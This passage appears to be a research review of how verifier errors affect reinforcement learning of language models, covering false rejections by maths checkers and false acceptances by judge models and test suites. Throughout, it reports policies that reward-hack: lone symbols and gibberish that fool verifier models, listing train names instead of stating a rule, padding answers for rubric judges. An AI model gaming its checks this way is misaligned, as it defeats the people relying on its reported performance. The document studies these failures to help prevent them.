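When researchers plant an error in a verifier, they know the cause and can measure the damage exactly, but the error may be easier to exploit than one that arises in practice. Most of Egashira and colleagues' triggers worked every time, and the "python" trigger became almost harmless when it worked only half the time. The phrases in their larger test had to appear in at least 5% of the untrained model's answers. A real verifier's errors may occur only some of the time, or only on answers that the policy almost never writes. A real verifier may also have several weaknesses that interact, as the two rules about English and "Certainly" did.

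The triggers also depend on the task. Writing Python was a bad way to add decimals because the policy could not run the code. With a working interpreter, Python would probably have been one of the best ways, and the same planted error might have caused a plateau.

A policy may not learn to exploit verifier errors that were not deliberately planted. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks whose published tests accept some wrong programs every time. Although these false acceptances were systematic, the share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps. The wrong programs differed from task to task and looked like real attempts at a solution, so the policy had no common feature to learn.

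## False rejection by rule-based checkers and its cost in training

Rule-based checkers make systematic errors even when no one introduces them deliberately. They rarely accept wrong answers, but those Huang and colleagues tested rejected about one in seven correct answers. These false rejections usually do little harm to training when the answers are plain numbers, but can do a lot when they are equations, matrices or sentences.

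### From response to verdict

A checker has to find the answer before it can judge it. The model being trained usually has to put its final answer in a box, using a command in LaTeX, the markup language models use to write mathematics. The checker searches for that command and ignores the rest of the response. If there is no box, some checkers look for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last line, while others give no reward. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *xVerify* that the answer is harder to find in long responses, because they contain intermediate results and answers that the model later revises.

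The checker then normalises the answer and the reference by removing details such as spaces and formatting commands. It can reject a correct answer at this step if its rules miss a harmless difference. For example, LaTeX has two fraction commands that differ only in printed size, and one configuration of Math-Verify rejects one half written with the second command when the reference uses the first. A missing unit can cause the same problem, as when the reference is "18.8°" and the response is "18.8".

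Finally, the checker compares the two answers. The simplest checkers compare strings. More elaborate ones try string comparison, then numerical comparison within a tolerance, then computer algebra. They still fail when equivalent answers are in different notations, such as the interval (−∞, −5) and the inequality k < −5.

Two examples come from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software, rejected a right answer in both. One question asks for every positive x that satisfies

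log₄ x − logₓ 16 = 7/6 − logₓ 8

The reference answer is "2^(−2/3), 8" and the response's boxed answer is "8, 1/∛4". Extraction works and there is little to normalise, but the comparison is hard. A checker that pairs the items by position compares 8 with 2^(−2/3) and rejects the correct answer. If it tries both orders, it must still recognise that 1/∛4 equals 2^(−2/3).

The other question asks for the rents of two types of hotel room. The reference answer is a full sentence giving the rents as 240 yuan for type A and 210 yuan for type B. The response has "240 yuan (A), 210 yuan (B)" in its box. Removing spaces and formatting leaves a sentence and a list, which computer algebra cannot compare. A new rule could compare only the numbers, but it would also accept the wrong answer "240 yuan (B), 210 yuan (A)".

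### Rewriting the reference answer

Xin's audit found false rejections without human labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong. These rewrites, together with some that deliberately changed the meaning, produced 307,420 verdicts from four configurations.

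| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted, within scope | Accepted, all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade (string, number, algebra) | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 42% |

The middle column gives the published results, which count only the kinds of answer each configuration is meant to handle. The last column adds the other kinds, using the rejection rates Xin reports for them. The string normaliser leads in the middle column but not in the last, because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction.

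The cascade never rejected a rewrite that it could process. All its failures were cases where it returned no verdict, usually because it could not parse the expression. A training program that gives no reward without a verdict would treat these cases as rejections.

Math-Verify's default setting rejected rewritten sets about as often as rewrites with changed spaces or punctuation (37.5% and 37.2%). Changes to spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of its failures, but they also made up about half of the rewrites, while sets made up only 2%. Xin concludes from the 93% figure that the main problem is untidy text, not difficult mathematics. Which failure matters more in training depends on what the policy writes, and the audit did not include any model's answers or any training.

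The audit also shows that loosening the rules can make a checker accept wrong answers. The cascade allows a numerical error of up to one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. The other three configurations rejected all the off-by-one answers.

### How many rejected answers were right

Xu and colleagues measured false rejection on real responses. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They then collected the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier rejected. Two language models rechecked these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake. The most common cause of false rejection was natural language in the response or the reference, followed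 by formatting and then notation.

Of the responses Prime Verifier rejected, 38.5% were correct. This differs from the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 38.5% as a share of all responses. The model generated about a million responses, of which about 774,000 were not among the rejections. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted all of those, it rejected about 10% of correct answers.

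The share of right answers that rules miss can also exceed the share of their rejections that are wrong. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can gain olympiad skills from textbooks, checks answers with rules and then has a language model recheck the rejections. The model reversed 29.3% of them, a smaller share than in Xu and colleagues' audit. But the rules had accepted only 739 answers, and the model recovered another 1,753, so by this count the rules missed 70% of right answers. That figure may be too high, since language models tend to be lenient. *StudyBench* still uses only the rules as a training reward, to keep precision high.

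Some of the recovered answers are also debatable. Xu and colleagues count 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27% among the false rejections, but a strict teacher might mark these answers wrong.

### What the policy loses

False rejections matter most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. Suppose a policy generates a group of eight answers to each question and the checker rejects 20% of correct answers at random. If the policy is correct half of the time, nearly every group still contains an accepted answer. If it is correct 10% of the time, the share of groups with an accepted answer falls from 57% to 49%. Under GRPO, a group with no accepted answer provides no training signal, even if it contains a correct answer.

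Xu and colleagues measured false rejection while training two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 hard questions. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no answer in 50% of groups, but when language models rechecked the responses, that share fell to 35%. So about three in ten of the groups in which Prime Verifier accepted no answer contained a right answer that the policy could have learned from. The gap narrowed later in training.

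They also give a proof that false rejections slow learning, but it is weaker evidence than the lost groups. They measure learning by how far each update moves the policy, and conclude that accurate rewards move it further. The proof assumes that the success rate rises at every step without doubling. It also assumes, without saying so, that the gap in success rate between the two training runs stays constant. Even if both assumptions hold, a larger update is not always a better one.

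Real false rejections probably cluster by question, because answers to the same question tend to have the same form. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. Eight verdicts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, by the standard survey-sampling formula 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53). Clustering was strong for fractions, roots and intervals and almost absent for units. But Xin calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts, without human labels, and acknowledges that it may partly reflect how hard each question is.

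If errors cluster by question, a 20% false-rejection rate may mean that the checker accepts every correct answer to most questions but rejects every correct answer to the rest. Sampling more answers to those remaining questions would not help the policy.

A false rejection can also discourage a sound method. In the logarithm problem, a solver who converts to base 2 gets 2^(−2/3), while one who uses base 4 gets 4^(−1/3), or 1/∛4, by an equally valid method. If the checker recognises only the first form and a group contains both, the update makes the base-4 solution less likely, including its correct steps. Over many problems, the policy could lose methods that lead to unusual forms, though none of these studies measured this.

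The policy's style may also shift toward forms that the checker can parse. This can be harmless, as in Gupta and Joshi's report that policies learned to add a box to pass Math-Verify. But leaving out units because the checker can't parse them would make the answers less useful to people.

This drift also makes training look more effective than it is. Suppose a model solves half of the problems in a test, but the checker can read only 80% of its right answers, so it scores 40%. If the model learns to write every answer in a form the checker can read, its score rises to 50% even though it has learned no mathematics.

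Changing the style of an answer cannot prevent every false rejection. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, Prime Verifier rejected the answer "stopped" when the reference was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often". The policy is not given the reference, so it cannot determine which wording would pass.

### Rechecking rejected answers

To reduce false rejections, Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half right and half wrong, labelled by larger language models. The examples included both real rejected answers and synthetic ones. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It added 6% to the time of each training step. A version that wrote out an analysis first gave similar results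 but raised the training time from 19 hours to 54.

The researchers trained each policy with and without TinyV on 5,000 questions from Big-Math, a large set of mathematics problems. As a further baseline, they trained on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, a dataset whose answers are easy to check.

| Policy | Training questions | Checker | HardVerify-Math | Mean of three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
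| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Prime Verifier + TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | Prime Verifier | 53.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | Prime Verifier + TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | Prime Verifier | 55.8% | 56.9% |

TinyV raised average accuracy across the four tests by 2.6 points for the first policy and 2.8 for the second. Most of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions the researchers chose because Prime Verifier had rejected a right answer to each. On the other three tests, which use ordinary competition problems, the gains averaged 0.2 and 1.6 points. The researchers had also picked Big-Math training questions known to cause false rejections, so the gain on a typical dataset would probably be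 smaller.

The choice of graders makes the true gain harder to judge. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, and it may share some of TinyV's leniency, since TinyV was trained on labels from language models. Prime Verifier graded the other tests, so it may have rejected correct answers in forms that the policy had learned to use when trained with TinyV.

Another way to avoid false rejections is to leave out questions that are hard to check. On HardVerify-Math, both policies did worse after training on easily checked questions (the DeepScaleR rows) than after training on Big-Math with the faulty checker. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

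Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-acceptance rate is unreported. This omission is important because TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can lower the false-rejection rate but not the false-acceptance rate. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 100 are right, and the rules accept 80 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. TinyV then checks the remaining 20 right answers and 900 wrong ones. If it accepted 5% of the wrong answers, it would add 45 false acceptances while recovering at most 20 right answers. The accuracy gains suggest that TinyV did more good than harm in these runs, but they do not show whether a policy could learn to exploit it in a longer run.

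### When the harm is small

The best argument that false rejections do little harm is that much more accurate verifiers sometimes barely improve training. Chen and colleagues found that Math-Verify was 65.9% accurate on a test set of varied questions, while their own 7-billion-parameter xVerify model was 97.5% accurate. But Gupta and Joshi found that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the training reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

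The gap is partly due to the test's multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify handles very badly. On mathematics alone, the accuracies were 86.7% and 96.4%. The test set also mixed responses from many models and prompts, whereas a single policy writes in a more uniform style and can adapt it to the checker.

Xin's study of real groups also suggests that policies seldom write correct answers in forms that a strict checker rejects. Exact string matching accepted 24.7% of the small Qwen model's answers, and the most flexible of four sets of rules accepted 26.3%. Switching between any two of them changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. This comparison doesn't count correct answers that all four rejected, so it shows only that the choice among these rules mattered little.

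In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested directly how the form of the answer affects how much false rejection harms training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets with three verifiers. The datasets were DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numerical, and their own Principia Collection, whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. The table gives average accuracy across several tests, on which the untrained model averaged 13.3%.

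| Verifier used for the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| General-verifier (1.5B model) | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large model) | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The large model beat the rules by 1.8 points with numerical answers and by 15.5 points with the more complex answers. Training on the more complex answers with Math-Verify lowered accuracy on two sets of numerical competition problems, from 12.5% to 5.5% on one and from 10.2% to 4.0% on the other. The researchers do not explain these drops.

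Two other papers that trained verifiers, *CoSineVerifier* (2025) and *CompassVerifier* (2025), also report better training results with their models than with Math-Verify. But replacing the rules with a model can also make training results worse. On the Principia Collection, General-verifier produced a worse policy than Math-Verify did, and that policy scored below the untrained model. This happened even though General-verifier agreed with human judges far more often on 168 answers about which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed (83% of the time, against 6% for Math-Verify). Aggarwal and colleagues did not establish why. A plausible reason is that General-verifier accepts too many wrong answers, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests.

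## False acceptance and reward hacking with real verifiers

A language model that rechecks rejected answers may also accept wrong ones. Some policies have learned to exploit such errors and have stopped solving problems, while others were rewarded for wrong answers throughout training with little measurable harm.

### When false acceptance becomes reward hacking

False acceptance leads to reward hacking under three conditions. The policy must sometimes produce the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts, the verifier must accept it often enough, and producing it must be easier than solving the problem.

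The last two conditions come down to a comparison of rewards. Suppose that a policy uses an exploit in a share e of its answers to a question. The verifier accepts the exploit with probability a and the policy's ordinary attempts with probability s. The average reward is then ea + (1 − e)s, and the exploit beats that average by

a − [ea + (1 − e)s] = (1 − e)(a − s)

The exploit spreads on that question if a is greater than s. An exploit that works 30% of the time earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on a question the policy solves 10% of the time, but less on one it solves 60% of the time. Reward hacking is therefore most likely to start on hard questions, and it can then spread to easier ones through the shared weights.

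The first condition depends on how often the policy happens to produce the exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates this from the number of exploits that earn a reward at each training step. If 4% of a policy's responses are empty in a certain way and the judge accepts a tenth of those, about one exploit per step earns a reward, or 300 over a 300-step run. A policy had exploited a deliberately weakened judge at about that level of exposure. If only 0.3% of responses were of that kind, about 22 exploits would earn a reward over the run.

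A policy may also find an exploit and still have trouble using it. In Wang and colleagues' runs with planted biases, use of the favoured feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of exploitation in every case except one, where the feature was a strict layout. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

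### A more accurate verifier that the policy hacked

Huang and colleagues tracked both the training reward and the oracle reward with several verifiers. They started with static tests, in which a verifier judges a fixed set of answers. They collected 2,000 responses to questions from each of four mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. These labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (kappa of 0.93).

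All three rule-based checkers had very high precision, but their recall varied. The simplest one, which mostly compares strings, rejected about one right answer in seven, and its recall was 78% on Skywork-OR1, a difficult dataset. The other two, which can parse mathematical notation, had average recall of 92% and 93%. On general science questions, recall was between 35% and 58%.

The researchers had a language model recheck whatever the rules rejected, as Xu and colleagues did with TinyV. One version used an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another used the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. On answers the rules rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

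They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on two mathematics datasets, and accuracy on a graduate-level science benchmark after training on general science questions.

| Source of reward | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
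| Rules only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules + off-the-shelf model | 57.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rules + General-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules + fine-tuned model | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

Adding the off-the-shelf model to the rules raised accuracy on DeepScaleR by 2.3 points and training time by about 26%. The fine-tuned model had done better in the static test but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. On the other two datasets, it produced a worse policy than the rules did.

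The 55.6% also doesn't reflect a collapse in accuracy, because the mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 training questions, and the researchers used GPT-4o to calculate the oracle reward. The training and oracle rewards stayed close until about step 450. Then the training reward jumped, the oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol or long, meaningless text. With the same verifier, the rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions.

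### Why static accuracy misled

The static test contained real attempts by competent models, so it hardly measured how a verifier would treat a response with no answer in it. If one test response in 1,000 were a lone symbol, a verifier that accepted every such response would lose only 0.1 points of accuracy. At the same frequency in training, where the policy wrote about 8,200 responses at each step, about eight per step would be lone symbols, and each one rewarded would make more of them likely. Checking with rules first does not prevent this, because responses that fail the rules go to the verifier model for a second verdict.

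Huang and colleagues therefore tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive response to 471 questions. The table shows how often four verifiers accepted three of these kinds, along with each verifier's recall in the static test.

| Verifier | Recall on rejected answers | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Misleading preamble | Hacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model | 49% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No |
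| Fine-tuned model | 62% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes |
| General-verifier | 86% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No |

These rates did not fully predict what happened in training either. Fine-tuning halved the verifier's acceptance of gibberish, yet the policy still learned to write gibberish. The off-the-shelf model accepted almost a quarter of lone symbols, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to do so, but the same policy exploited the fine-tuned model with the same kind of response. The prompts may also have mattered, since the fine-tuned model's prompt included the question and the two answers, while the off-the-shelf model's prompt, at least in the static test, included only the answers.

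Chance probably also played a part. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy trained against one judge collapsed with five of ten random seeds, mostly into empty responses. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

xVerify-3B, the only discriminative verifier in the table, resisted deception best. When it did the rechecking during training, the training and oracle rewards never differed by more than 0.004. The policy reached 21.7% on a set of olympiad-level problems, compared with 15.3% to 20.4% for the other DeepScaleR runs.

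Huang and colleagues give two reasons why discriminative verifiers might be harder to fool. A deceptive response can steer a generative verifier's written reasoning. A discriminative verifier is also trained only to tell right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. The second reason seems more convincing, since Zhao and colleagues' judges gave one-word verdicts without any reasoning and still accepted many empty answers. xVerify's resistance may also come partly from a high threshold, because models from the same family rejected many right answers in Li and colleagues' tests. The policy did not hack General-verifier, which is generative, so the format of the verdict cannot be the only factor.

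### Test suites that accept wrong programs

HumanEval is a popular set of programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding its tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19–29%, because the new tests caught wrong programs that the original ones had accepted.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined repairs to real software. According to Gupta and Joshi, an attacking model found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one benchmark. This figure is a share of tasks rather than a false-acceptance rate, and the attacker was trying to fool the tests. But Rajan also ran 873 solutions from a dataset that developers had used to train a coding model, and 19.4% passed the tests even though they behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the bug report described.

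Better tests are hard to produce automatically. In the same audit, language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, but 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

Zhang tested what these errors do in training. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about 105 more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks, taking the reward from the original tests in one set of runs and from the extra tests in the other. Each set used five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the data, and set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would count as harmless.

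Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On 292 other tasks, where both policies were scored with the extra tests, the policy trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

A more lenient verifier gives more reward even to an identical policy, so the higher training reward is not itself evidence of hacking. Hacking would make the gap in reward grow during training. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth, although the analysis of one would probably have missed a rise of four points.

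Zhang inspected all 2,821 of these programs and found real bugs in 47.6%. Others had failed because of a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. So roughly 7% of the rewards went to programs with real bugs.

The experiment met the first two conditions for reward hacking. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the tests accepted a given program every time. In about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training on these groups pushed the policy only towards programs that failed.

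A wrong program received no more reward than a right one, and the wrong programs had no common feature for the policy to learn. Even in the largest cluster of errors, all 55 buggy programs were different.

Because the errors existed before training, Zhang could predict where they would occur. Sixteen sample programs per task from the untrained model were enough to identify the tasks with weak tests. On those tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs later failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

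This is the best evidence that persistent false acceptances can be harmless, but the policies in the experiment gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the other MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on an extended version of HumanEval. The interval is therefore wide enough to include a loss of about a third of the average gain. Larger models and longer programs may also allow shortcuts that these short tasks did not.

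### A checker with no language model

A policy can also hack a checker that contains no language model, if the checker tests the wrong property. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe several trains, some going east and some west. The task is to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the proposed rule to the same trains and accepts it if it gives every train the right direction. A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

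To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the response again. A list of the old names fails this second check, but a rule about red cars still passes.

They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as the reward and one with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original check's score kept rising while the renamed check's levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

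The original checker worked as designed, since a list of names labels every train correctly. Accepting these lists counts as false acceptance only because the task was to find a rule. The exploit also meets all three conditions, because a model can easily write a list, the checker always accepts a correct one, and listing stays easy as the rules become harder to find.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to existing models, and 458 of the 498 shortcuts they counted were on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 nano used a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the larger GPT-5 used only four across all 1,000. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest.

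None of the eight models the researchers classed as trained without RLVR used these shortcuts, so they conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained with it. But two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR used none either, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 32B gives closer evidence, because the second had the same kind of RLVR training for longer. The first used no shortcuts and the second used 13. Only the training experiment directly shows that the checker caused the behaviour.

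### Rubric judges

Rubric judges give credit for each criterion separately, so a policy can gain reward from a judge's errors without abandoning the task. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the score from a panel of three frontier models levelled off. On a separate set of medical questions, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

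The growing share of wrong credits in these runs is weaker evidence of hacking. In science, the panel rejected 63% of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited early in training and 75% of those it newly credited late. This share could rise even if the judge's error rate stayed constant, because a policy that has stopped improving earns few new credits legitimately. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 19% and 28%.

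Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers climbed to 72%. The researchers point out that a judge too generous by a fixed amount could not produce this pattern.

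They also tried removing a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no shortcut would always earn a reward. The table shows Claude's scores.

| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

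Removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even with half of them removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

A policy can learn to write worse answers even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly, if the rubric omits something important. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so adding material usually raised the score.

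A policy may also learn to fool the model that supplies the oracle reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges produced responses that also misled the stronger judge used for evaluation, winning 89.6% of comparisons on one creative writing test. Agreement between the training and oracle rewards is therefore more reassuring when the oracle is a test suite or a person than when it is a language model.

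### Larger training runs

Gupta and Joshi note that the policies in these experiments rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Reports on larger or more ambitious runs give some idea of how often hacking occurs, but the developers fix errors as they find them, so the reports do not show what would have happened without those fixes.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training groups of agents on collective rewards, reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks during the run. The developers had audited the tasks beforehand, but they found many faults only when the agents tried to maximise reward. Some tasks exposed the reference solution or details of the hidden tests, and others were impossible because part of the problem was missing.

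*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to search for exploitable tasks before training. During training, a grader set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before the algorithm calculated the advantages. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both models in the report.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, found four confirmed hacks in 4,352 attempts, all on one flawed task. The developers attribute the hacks to faults in the tasks and grading rather than strategic deception by the model. They also warn that choosing training examples by their reward can make a rare exploit common, because a successful hack looks like a good example.

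These low rates count only the hacks that the auditors recognised, in runs with defences against them.

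## Choosing which error to risk

A developer who cannot remove a verifier's errors can often trade one kind for the other by moving a threshold, changing the prompt or adding a second check. Common advice is to prefer false rejections when the verifier supplies a training reward. This makes sense if the policy can learn to trigger false acceptances, but otherwise the added false rejections can do more harm than the false acceptances would have done.

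### Precision or J

The argument for risking false rejections is that a policy can often avoid them by changing its style, whereas a false acceptance that it can reproduce may ruin the training run. The comparison at J = 0.3 by Rad and colleagues, averaged over five runs per setting, also slightly favoured false rejections. In practice, risking false rejections rather than false acceptances means choosing the verifier with the higher precision.

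Gupta and Joshi attribute this advice to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, but in the paper's current version, Plesner and colleagues say their results establish no general preference between the two errors. Both of their model-based verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct answers during training. The 4B verifier had lower precision than the 30B one, and the reward it gave kept rising while its policy's test score fell. This may reflect the harm of false acceptance, but the researchers say the comparison does not isolate the two errors, because the verifiers differed in other ways and each judged only the policy it was training. A worse policy by itself lowers its verifier's precision.

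Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early, because more computing power cannot fix a run in which J is zero or negative. Precision alone can be a poor guide. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are right. One verifier accepts 10% of the right answers and no wrong ones, so its precision is 100% and its J is 0.10. Another accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so its precision is 80% and its J is 0.85. If the errors are random, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers (J/σ) is about 0.6 with the first verifier and 1.8 with the second.

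Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% still helped. The researchers used its verdicts to weight votes among the policy's own answers, and this beat training on a plain majority vote for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding answers based on the same verdicts made the results worse.

A higher J may also matter more than Rad and colleagues' theory implies. If random errors only slow learning, a developer can make up for them with more computing power. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by training two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with planted errors. The loss of accuracy persisted even with many more sampled answers per question. Training for longer, rather than sampling more answers, might still have closed the gap.

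The difficulty of a problem does not settle which error is worse. Xu and colleagues argue that false rejections deprive the policy of signal, and the loss is greatest where right answers are rare. But a false acceptance also does the most damage there. In the student project *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar study an algorithm that weights accepted answers by (N − K)/K, where N is the number of answers in the group and K is the number accepted. In a group of 16, the weight is 1 if the verifier accepts eight answers and 15 if it accepts only one. If that one answer is wrong, it still gets the largest weight possible for a group of that size.

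Some false acceptances do little harm because the policy cannot exploit them, as in Zhang's runs with weak test suites. Gupta and Joshi fall between the two camps. They consider rule-based rewards sound where hacking is a risk, but say that replacing rules with a judge swaps a benign error for a dangerous one only if the policy can trigger the judge's false acceptances.

Precision matters more when a developer uses a verifier to pick one answer from many rather than to train a model. *ROC-N-Reroll* proves that accuracy then depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold changes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the part of the curve near zero false acceptances determines the maximum accuracy. J describes only one point on that curve, so it does not indicate how well a verifier will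 perform at a much stricter threshold.

### The cost of each error

Precision and J both hide an assumption about how much each error costs. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

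(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_FR

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the verifier should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection, the verifier should accept an answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.8.

The rule needs a calibrated probability. A model that is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence will accept answers that the rule would reject. The probability also has to reflect how often the policy is right. Suppose some evidence is ten times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If the policy is right 10% of the time, an answer with this evidence has a 53% chance of being right. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the chance is 98%. With a threshold of 0.8, the verifier should reject the answer from the weak policy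 and accept the same answer from the strong one.

Maximising J is a special case of this rule. J is 1 minus the two error rates, weighted equally, but one rate is a share of wrong answers and the other a share of right answers. If 10% of answers are right, one percentage point of false acceptance covers nine times as many answers as one point of false rejection. Maximising J therefore amounts to treating each false acceptance as one-ninth as serious as a false rejection. The table shows the implied ratio for three policies, and what a verifier with a d′ of 2 should do if the true ratio is 4 to 1. At the threshold that maximises J, the verifier would accept 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones in every row.

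| Policy's answers that are right | Ratio C_FA : C_FR implied by maximising J | Right answers accepted at 4 : 1 | Wrong answers accepted at 4 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 : 9 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 62% | 5% |
| 80% | 4 : 1 | 84% | 16% |

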